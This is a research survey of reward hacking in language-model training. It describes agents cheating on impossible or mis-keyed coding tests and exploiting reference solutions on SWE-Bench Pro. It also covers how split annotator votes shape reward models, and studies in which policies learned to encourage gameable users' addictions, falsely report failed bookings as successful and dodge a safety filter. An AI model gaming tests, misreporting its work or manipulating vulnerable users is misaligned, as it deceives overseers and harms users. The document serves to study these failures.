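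Task difficulty also had the opposite effect from that in Roth and colleagues' puzzles. Agents cheated more on altered tasks whose original versions were easy. Honest work fails on every altered task, so difficulty cannot affect whether it succeeds. Greater difficulty may instead make cheating harder, because an agent has to understand a large body of code before it can find a way around the tests.

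Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports 600 episodes from September and October 2026, in which the models fell into two groups according to how they handled such tasks. Across three models, the agent clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of 264 cheating episodes (27%). Such an explanation at least tells the user that the test is faulty. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task, also finds that cheating remains common among current frontier models.

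Training can create this behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded hacks. The cheating carried over to the altered LiveCodeBench tasks, which the model had not trained on, where its rate rose from 3% to 38%. The study did not compare ambiguous training tasks with clear ones, so it does not show whether a model would learn to cheat faster from ambiguous tasks.

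### How a contested key differs

An arbitrary answer key marks only one of several right answers as correct. A contradictory key requires something the task rules out. A contested key records one side of a disagreement among careful people, and no experiment of this kind has used one.

The results may not carry over, because honest work often succeeds on a contested item. On the 60/40 item described earlier, a policy that gives the two answers in the same proportions as the annotators matches the key about 54% of the time. In the problem with 10¹⁸ valid values of A, an honest program has almost no chance of passing. A contested key therefore gives a policy much less incentive to read the test file or tamper with it.

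A policy could instead raise its reward on contested items by learning the annotators' shared preferences, such as a preference for longer answers. None of the detectors in these studies would flag this, because they are built to catch edited tests, copied outputs and programs that fail on held-back cases, and a policy that has learned such a preference gives ordinary answers that many people would defend. It would even do well on held-back items if the same annotators had labelled them.

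### Training on faulty keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) more directly addresses how faulty answer keys affect training. Zhu and Kang began with mathematics answers that earlier researchers had used as deliberately wrong keys. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated these answers, and they did not match the original key. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them and found that eight were correct.

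They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. For 9.0% of the set, the original key left out a valid answer. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format. Altogether, 16.4% of the answers labelled wrong were correct, which shows that an incomplete key can penalise correct work even in mathematics.

After removing those answers, Zhu and Kang trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answer keys. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than after training on correct keys, and about the same as after training that rewarded any boxed answer. During training, however, it earned 149% more reward on average than the model trained on correct keys.

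The extra reward came from answers the model was already likely to give, because the wrong answer keys were its own earlier mistakes. Training then made those answers even more likely, and the model's responses became less varied. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

This would count as hacking under the broad definition given earlier, but a developer would have to address it differently from hard-coding. The model attempted the task as set, and the answer it already favoured matched the key. It did not need to discover a shortcut, so there is no suspicious step for a monitor to catch. The developer can fix this by correcting the key, but that would not stop a policy that has learned to copy expected outputs, because copying also works on correctly keyed items.

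Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people. They sampled 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with the queries that answer them. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, which changed 372 examples (62%). Zhu and Kang trained five models on both the original and the corrected versions. Compared with training on the corrected version, training on the original lowered accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1% on a test set that had also been corrected.

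Ambiguous questions are one reason such datasets contain errors, but few of these 600 examples seem to have been contested, since the researchers had to resolve only two conflicts between a correction and its check. The experiment shows that leaving faulty answer keys in place lowers accuracy, even when informed people can agree on the corrections. Because it didn't measure hacking, it doesn't show whether the models learned to exploit those keys.

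### How common faulty and disputed keys are

Recent audits have found many overly strict tests in coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about one in six tasks in the whole benchmark even if the others are sound. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for additional features.

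In one task, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct program that uses another name fails. The agent cannot see these tests, but it may remember the name from the published solution, which could help it pass just as reading the tests would. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that introduced the required feature.

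OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. A review by AI agents with a final human judgment found 200 of them broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, and tests so weak that incomplete work could pass. The engineers picked weak tests as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did, which shows that reviewers can disagree even about what is wrong with a task.

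SWE-Bench Pro is also where Luo and colleagues found the most hacking. They examined passing runs and counted a task as hacked if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited a weakness, most often access to the reference solution through the project's version history. Among tasks that all the compared models from the same developer had passed, the share counted as hacked rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The models did not all run under the same conditions, so the figures describe these runs, not fixed traits of the models.

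When Fable 5.1 stopped using the exploits, it often failed the tasks. It passed 13 fewer than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had hacked 12 of those. If the tests for such tasks reject correct programs, copying the reference solution may have been one of the few ways to pass. The tasks may also have been too hard. Comparing the hacked tasks with the ones OpenAI's reviewers found broken would help separate the two explanations.

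Science benchmarks can include questions on which experts disagree. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 expert questions and describes their solutions as unambiguous. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the questions in *HLE-Verified* and accepted only 668 unchanged. They repaired 1,143 and left 689, or 28%, as uncertain. Some of those 689 involve unresolved disagreement between experts. Others depend on unusual assumptions or on knowledge that the reviewers lacked, so the share of contested questions is smaller than 28%, by an unknown amount.

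*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports a narrower audit that tried to count the disputed keys separately. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, examined 321 chemistry and biology questions from the exam. It found that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

The exam's selection method probably increased the share of questions with these faults. Its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, the filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Later expert review can remove some of the faulty questions.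 A developer who selects hard training problems in the same way would also collect a larger share of wrong and disputed keys.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary how much human annotators disagree about the training items and then measure hacking in the trained policy. The nearest studies replace the annotators with models or formulas. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, using either a weaker or a stronger model as the grader. The stronger grader, which agreed more often with a panel of other models, reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. But the study treated the panel's majority verdict as the truth, so any disagreement with it counted as a grading error.

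*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates three annotators who score tempting but undesirable outcomes differently, and lowers the reward where their scores diverge. One annotator is cautious, one is partly deceived and one is erratic, so their disagreement comes from error and noise rather than differences of opinion.

A direct test would train copies of one policy on two sets of items, one with nearly unanimous annotator votes and one with split votes. The starting policy would have to earn the reward equally often on both sets, or any difference in hacking might again come from difficulty. The researchers would also need a measure of success other than the answer key, such as fresh votes from a different group of annotators, to tell whether the policy had improved at the task or only learned the first group's habits.

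## What a reward model learns from split votes

A reward model's scores can in principle reflect a split vote, because they can show a narrow preference as well as a strong one. Whether they do depends on which votes developers keep and how they combine them.

### From vote shares to scores

The usual formula for the preference probability, given earlier, is called the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets it out, each response has a hidden strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. The score r is the logarithm of that strength. If p is the probability that a person prefers A, the model therefore implies

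r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60% of people prefer A, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If 98% prefer A, it is 3.89.

When a vote is close, a feature unrelated to content can change which reply the reward model ranks higher. Suppose, as an illustration, that these percentages reflect content alone, and that the model has learned to add 0.5 to the score of any reply with a bulleted list, which only B has. In the 60/40 case, B now scores about 0.1 more than A. In the 98/2 case, A still leads by 3.39, and the model predicts that 97% of people would choose it. A bonus of 0.5 can reverse the ranking whenever the majority is below 62%.

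GRPO amplifies the difference during training because it divides by the spread of scores in the group. For example, a group of eight responses might have four with A's content and four with B's, with a list in two of each. On the 98/2 prompt, responses with a list have an average advantage of +0.13, and those with A's content have +0.99. On the 60/40 prompt, the averages are +0.78 and +0.63. The same bonus pushes the policy towards lists about six times as hard on the 60/40 prompt, and harder than the content pushes it towards A.

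Features of this kind help to predict real votes. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models explicit measures of a reply's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. Accuracy at identifying the preferred reply rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of this gain is legitimate, since people may really want a shorter reply or a refusal.

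### Keeping one vote or the majority

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If a share q of the votes on a pair went to A and the model predicts a probability P, the average loss is

−[q × ln P + (1 − q) × ln(1 − P)]

The expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when P, the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers the first response, equals q, the share of votes that response received. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on every vote should therefore learn a reward difference of about 0.41, or ln(0.6/0.4), for a pair that split 60/40.

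Many datasets no longer contain every vote. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowd workers' preferences with experts' preferences. It could not use the public release of HelpSteer2, a large preference dataset, because the release contained only combined scores and no annotator identities.

A reward model can still learn how opinion splits from one random vote per pair, because similar pairs taken together preserve the split. If 60% of people prefer the longer reply in each of 1,000 similar pairs, about 600 of the 1,000 recorded votes will favour it, and the model can learn a reward difference of 0.41.

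*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, compared three reward models using pairs that three annotators had each voted on. The first model was trained on all the votes, the second on one random vote per pair, and the third only on unanimous pairs. On new pairs where all three annotators agreed, their accuracy was 70.6%, 71.0% and 70.9% respectively, up from 66.8% before training. When scored against single random votes, all three were between 59% and 60% accurate, hardly better than the untrained model, so an evaluation that used only single votes would have missed the improvement.

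Majority labels distort the vote share even across many pairs. For a 60/40 item, the majority shares calculated earlier were 68% with five annotators and 97% with 100. These correspond to score differences of 0.77 and about 3.5, and the larger is close to the difference for a 98/2 pair. If the developer keeps only the winner, hiring more annotators makes a contested pair look more settled.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained the same kind of reward model on vote shares and on majority labels. Majority labels produced larger score differences. On MultiPref, a dataset with four votes per pair, majority labels raised accuracy on one benchmark from 71.7% with vote shares to 75.9%, but lowered it on another from 59.3% to 57.1%. On the second benchmark, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.236 with vote shares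 and 0.295 with majority labels, compared with 0.25 for a model that always predicts 50%.

Fang and colleagues then trained a small policy against each reward model and used a separate, stronger reward model to judge the results. The policy trained on majority-label rewards soon got worse, which they attribute to reward hacking. The two reward models did about equally well at picking the best of several finished responses, so the weakness appeared when a policy was trained against the majority-label model.

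This is close to the missing experiment from the previous section, but it changes how the data record disagreement, not how much people disagree. The judge of quality was also a reward model, with its own biases. Even so, the result is direct evidence that discarding the vote split can make a reward easier to exploit.

### How models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues, whose figures on diverging preferences appeared earlier, also looked at why people disagree and what reward models do in those cases. They used about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured opposite replies and at least one preference was more than slight. From samples of these pairs they drew up ten causes in four groups:

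| Group | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
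| Errors | Mistakes and broken output | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Sorting the pairs also takes judgment, and three of the researchers who labelled the same samples agreed only moderately. But length is the most common cause in both datasets, and a policy can change length on almost any prompt without any subject knowledge.

The reward models scored one reply well above the other even when annotators disagreed about which was better. In one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, the two replies' scores differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called the pair a tie, and 1.22 when they disagreed. The average difference rose to 1.34 on the pairs that divided annotators most, where they had strong preferences in opposite directions.

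Training on every vote made the Bradley–Terry models less confident in general but did not help in identifying disputed pairs. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability the models gave to the reply they scored higher fell from 79% to 67%. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small difference between two replies' scores predicted that people would disagree. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they had trained on all votes or on majority labels.

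This result need not contradict the calculation above, in which a model trained on all votes learns the vote share. That calculation assumes the model can predict from the text how people will split, and these models predicted individual votes correctly only about two thirds of the time. A model that has learned little more than a mild general preference for longer replies would give similar score differences for a pair that splits 60/40 and one that splits 90/10. Reward models that output a spread of scores were better at identifying disputed pairs.

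Language models acting as judges were just as decisive. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 73.1% of agreed pairs, 73.8% of disputed pairs and 76.0% of the most strongly disputed pairs, compared with 42.6% of agreed ties. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often in disputed pairs overall (57.3%) than in agreed pairs (64.6%), but not in the most strongly disputed ones.

The judge also favored certain kinds of replies on disputed pairs. When one reply complied with a request and the other refused, the complying reply won 68% of the time and lost 18%. On underspecified prompts, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.94. Both are reasonable ways to handle an unclear request, but a policy trained by such a judge would have a steady incentive to stop asking, much as policies in the earlier experiments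 learned to use the particular words or formats a judge favored.

### Pooled votes as an election

The difference of 0.41 assumes that annotators compare A only with B. A real dataset contains many responses, and the reward model has to fit all the comparisons with one score per response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when annotators differ in ways the data do not record, such as income, values or how they understood the instructions, these scores rank responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory.

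The Borda count of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score.

Suppose people can receive one of three replies. Reply A is detailed, B is short with an example, and C is short without one. Sixty per cent of people want detail and 40% want brevity:

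| Reply | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 0.70 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

A wins 60% of the vote against both B and C, so its count is 0.60. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 0.70. The reward model therefore ranks B first, even though A has the highest average value and wins both head-to-head votes. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.31 above A, which predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A.

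In this example, the majority favours the option with the higher average value in every pair, but the ranking is still wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist. Voting theorists have long known about a related weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) apply this point to training on preferences.

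Including C puts B ahead of A, although nobody ranks C first. Everyone prefers B to C, so every comparison between them raises B's score. If the dataset contained only A and B, A would lead by 0.41. A developer who collects comparisons from a model that writes many poor short replies could therefore reward good short replies over detailed ones, even though people's preferences have not changed. Real datasets do not pair responses uniformly, so their rankings only approximate the Borda count, but those rankings also depend on which responses the annotators compared.

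Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and C's would rise to 0.50, so A would win.

A vote records which reply a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Those users slightly prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the minority who need the grant. Mentioning it would have the higher average value, yet a model trained on the votes learns to leave it out. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

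The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every response. Ordinary mistakes often fit this description, so the method works fairly well with careless annotators. Differences in values usually don't fit it, because they are large for some responses and absent for others.

Votes can also split because annotators were asked different questions and the data doesn't record which one each answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half the votes were about which reply was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. They then tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness votes and 25.1%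 for the model trained on both. A policy trained with the combined model would therefore get more reward for the harmful answer on about a quarter of these prompts, even though annotators asked about harm had voted against such answers.

### Acceptable replies that lose the vote

Annotators who must choose between two replies pick a winner even when both are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead showed 20 Malaysian participants three replies to each prompt and had them mark each reply as acceptable or not. The paper's opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it means the formation of Malaysia.

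Three people judged the replies to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more replies were each accepted by at least two judges. A rule that keeps only the most accepted reply would discard the others. Replies in positions A, B and C had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts, but under the single-winner rule they won 57, 36 and 14. The rule discarded 30% of all acceptances for A, 55% for B and 80% for C.

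The losses partly reflect how the rule breaks ties, because 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw, and if each judgment were an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-supported replies, close to the 79% observed. So people often find several replies acceptable, but the 79% figure doesn't show that those replies reflect different cultural points of view. A handful of examples from the participants' written reasons give some evidence that they do.

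Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A real one would give the losing replies lower scores, perhaps only slightly lower, rather than erase them. But reinforcement learning acts on those differences, so under a weak KL penalty, a reply that nearly everyone accepts can nearly disappear from the policy's output when another reply scores slightly higher.

### Leaving out disputed pairs

Developers often deal with split votes by removing them. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset covering text, images and other media, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on a winner. The standard release of HelpSteer2 also leaves out the pairs with the highest disagreement.

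There is a case for filtering out weak preferences, because they are unstable even within one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same reply 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences. Such a filter removes a lot of noise, but it also removes slight preferences that people really hold.

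Requiring a unanimous vote reduces the number of contested pairs but does not remove them all either, and those that remain look more one-sided than they are. With three annotators, a 60/40 pair gets a unanimous vote 28% of the time, and 77% of those votes favour A. Across many such pairs, the unanimous votes imply a score difference of 1.22, three times the true 0.41.

Some developers correct labels as well as removing them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that keeps a vote if two reward models agree with it and reverses it if they do not. People agreed with 86% of the votes it kept and 92% of its reversals, which suggests that many of the original votes were mistakes. But on a contested pair, most people would also agree with a reversal that overruled a minority opinion, so this check cannot distinguish those reversals from corrected mistakes.

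A gentler option is to give close pairs less weight. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that counts a pair ten times if one reply is much better, three times if it is better and once if it is slightly better. Because all pairs share the same parameters, this gives the clear pairs more influence on what the model learns about features such as length. It doesn't change the best score difference for a single pair considered alone.

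Giving clear pairs more weight than close ones can weaken or strengthen a reward model's bias, depending on the clear pairs. Suppose the model can detect only length, and the longer reply wins 60% of 1,000 close pairs. If the longer reply wins half of 1,000 clear pairs, weighting the clear pairs ten to one cuts the bonus for length from 0.20 to 0.04. If it wins 70% of them, perhaps because careful answers tend to be longer, the same weighting raises the bonus from 0.62 to 0.80. The model will then apply that larger bonus to prompts where people disagree about length.

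The same happens when a developer removes the disputed pairs. The reward model still has to score replies to similar prompts if the policy meets them in training, and it can only apply what it learned from pairs on which people agreed. In those pairs, one reply is usually visibly worse, so they teach the model little about ranking two good replies.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with summaries of online posts. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a deliberate mix and a random sample. The mix produced the most accurate model and the low-agreement set by far the least accurate.

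The high-agreement model did well on qualities that are easier to judge. Its scores correlated at 0.75 with expert ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.35 for the mixed model. The mixed model did better on coherence and on relevance, which is harder to judge, where its correlation was 0.74 compared with 0.51. When Gooding and Mansoor trained policies against these reward models, training against the high-agreement model failed to improve two of three measures of overlap with human-written summaries. They warn that such a model may learn superficial signs of quality. The study covers one task, and its random sample happened to resemble the mix, but it shows that disputed pairs can hold useful information as well as noise.

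*CharacterFlywheel* found almost no difference between reward models trained on unanimous pairs and those trained on all pairs, but it compared them on unanimous pairs. That comparison cannot show how a model trained only on unanimous pairs scores responses to the prompts that filtering removed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest removing disputed prompts from the policy's training as well, or handling them separately, so that the policy does not learn to serve a single viewpoint. The developer must first identify those prompts, but collecting several votes on every pair is expensive, and the score differences of an ordinary reward model do not show which prompts are disputed.

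## Policies that exploit differences between graders

A policy that cannot tell who will grade its response does best to give the answer most graders prefer. On the 60/40 item described earlier, always answering A satisfies 60% of graders. If the prompt reveals which side the grader is on, the policy can earn the reward every time just by giving the answer that grader prefers.

A policy can learn to exploit differences between graders only if its prompts contain some clue about the grader, such as a stated opinion or a personal profile. Graders associated with that clue must also reward a behaviour that other graders do not, and the policy must sometimes produce that behaviour by chance. GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, so it reinforces the behaviour after prompts with the clue and discourages it after other prompts, even if the policy is never told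 what the clue means.

Developers often want a policy to adapt to its users, for example by giving short replies to people who prefer short replies. Adapting becomes reward hacking when the right response does not depend on what the grader wants to hear, as with a question of fact, or when the grader rewards something harmful.

A policy usually has no information about the paid annotators whose votes train a reward model, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. But when chatbot users rate replies to their own messages, each prompt can give the policy information about the person grading the reply.

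### Targeting a vulnerable minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues first demonstrated this kind of targeting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from another language model, which simulated users and rated replies from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the policy on both, and repeated the process.

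The experiments used four settings with simulated users. Therapy users described problems such as gambling or drinking. Booking users wanted a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed and they could not see the error. Advice users were unsure whether to try something risky, and political users revealed their leanings in their questions. At first, every user was "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win good ratings. Within a few rounds, the policy was encouraging addictions, reporting failed bookings as successful and agreeing with extreme political views.

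Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Gameable users rewarded the policy for encouraging their harmful habits, while the others rewarded it for sound advice. Each user had a short profile with hints about whether they were easily led or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

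The clue could also be unrelated to any weakness. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from profiles of gullible people, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with users described as gullible. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the policy had to infer the user's type from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with other users.

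The researchers wrote these preferences into the simulation, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. Few careful people would defend encouraging a gambler, so the example isn't a contested item either. But a policy can learn to exploit differences between graders as long as they reward different things and some clue distinguishes them, and both conditions can hold for contested items.

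### Why average approval hides targeting

Suppose every user rates sound advice 0.6, while the gameable 2% rate encouragement 0.9 and the rest rate it 0.2. A policy that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.600, and one that encourages the gameable users but gives everyone else sound advice averages 0.606. A developer who watches the average sees a tiny improvement and no unhappy users.

The training signal for the few gameable users is much stronger than the average suggests. If one of eight replies to such a user is encouraging, GRPO gives that reply an advantage of +2.65, the same as if every user were gameable. These updates are just less frequent because few users are gameable.

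General tests can miss the behaviour too. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The policy trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. A test won't trigger the behaviour if its prompts lack the clue.

Averages are even less informative on contested questions. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a model can appear to represent many views across all users while repeating each user's own view back to them. On the 60/40 item, a policy that always agrees with the user will answer A to 60% of people and B to 40%, which matches the human vote shares even though no user hears the opposing view.

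### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. The policy's scores on the general tests improved, however, which made the remaining harmful behaviour harder to detect.

They also had GPT-4o-mini review conversations and remove harmful ones before training. None of the four versions of this filter they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter had access to the failed booking and instructions to treat hiding an error as deception, but it still missed much of this behaviour.

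In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

### Feedback from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reactions from people using Meta's chatbot to train a reward model that predicted whether a reply would receive a heart. They combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. A version with a smaller weight received 9.7% more hearts and lost less on the helpfulness score.

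Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. When training put too much weight on hearts, the policy began to close its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Hearts were also concentrated in certain uses, including personal writing and emotional bonding with the chatbot, so the reward mostly reflected what people in those conversations liked. Across ten chatbot versions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts. It therefore predicted average approval well, but this average could not reveal a policy that treated a small group badly.

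More recent models can also use signs of vulnerability without any such training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) gave assistants a hidden sales goal and compared how they treated customers who did or did not disclose a difficulty. Across nine open models, disclosing distress raised the rate of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points, and disclosing money trouble raised it by 10.4. Customers who revealed that they knew little were exploited slightly less. The goal came from instructions, so this is not evidence about what models learn from reward, but it suggests that current models can already recognise the clues a policy would need.

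### When training increases agreement with the user

The most common clue about a grader is an opinion in the prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a policy more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

Their derivation starts from the ideal solution given earlier, which weights each response by e^(r/β). Let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with the false belief. Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over replies that agree, and M₀ the average over replies that do not. After training, the probability of agreeing is

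p′ = pM₁ / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

and the change is

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

Every factor except M₁ − M₀ is positive if the reference model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't, so agreement rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. Under a strong KL penalty, this happens when agreeing replies score higher on average. Under a weak penalty, the highest-scoring replies mostly determine M₁ and M₀, so a few flattering replies with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

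Suppose the reference model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.41 more than every correction, which is the difference a 60/40 vote implies. Training then raises agreement to 39% with β = 1 and to 96% with β = 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues trace the score difference back to votes on mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If P is the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing reply, training increases agreement when the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over mixed pairs is positive. This assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can fit the votes exactly and a strong KL penalty. Training can reduce agreement even if the agreeing reply wins most pairs. For example, if it gets 60% of the vote in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth, the average is −0.09, and agreement falls slightly.

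Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's belief. The second reason matters most when people grade replies to their own prompts. Suppose 40% of people hold a false belief and everyone votes for the reply that matches their own view. Independent annotators will prefer the correction by 60 to 40, even when the user holds the false belief. If users who hold the false belief grade their own conversations, the agreeing reply always wins. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that letting people grade replies to their own prompts produces more sycophantic policies, but did not test this.

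One experiment tested existing reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. It compared 64 agreeing replies with 64 corrections for each prompt, and the agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. A model then wrote several replies to each prompt, and the one with the highest score was kept. As the number of replies grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This supports the claim that the reward shapes behaviour, but the experiment did not measure the annotators' votes, so the claim that those votes shape the reward rests on the mathematics.

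### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. They looked for the policy closest to the ordinary trained one that agrees no more often than the reference model. The penalty that produces it is

λ = β ln(M₁/M₀)

or zero if agreement would not have risen. In the example above, λ is 0.41, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. The penalty prevents training from making sycophancy worse, but it leaves whatever sycophancy the reference model already had. A developer could also use one average penalty for all prompts with a false belief, which would be easier to apply.

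The paper proves that this correction is the smallest one that works but does not train a policy with it. It cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among finished replies. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model that scored replies against written criteria learned to reward sycophancy, although the preferences came from a model guided by a document that discourages it. Penalising sycophancy reduced the difference between the ratings that identical content received when users approved of it and when they disapproved. Neither experiment shows whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

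The penalty also requires the developer to know that the user is wrong. On a contested item, neither side is known to be wrong, so the formula gives no reason to penalise agreement with either. A developer who penalised agreement anyway would train the policy to contradict people on both sides.

### Are close votes worse?

The theory gives two reasons to expect more sycophancy on questions of fact where opinion is closely divided. One is that a small bonus for agreeing with the user, like the bonus for bulleted lists described earlier, can reverse a close vote but not a clear one. If annotators otherwise vote for what they believe, a bonus of 0.5 puts the agreeing reply ahead once more than about 38% of them share the user's mistake.

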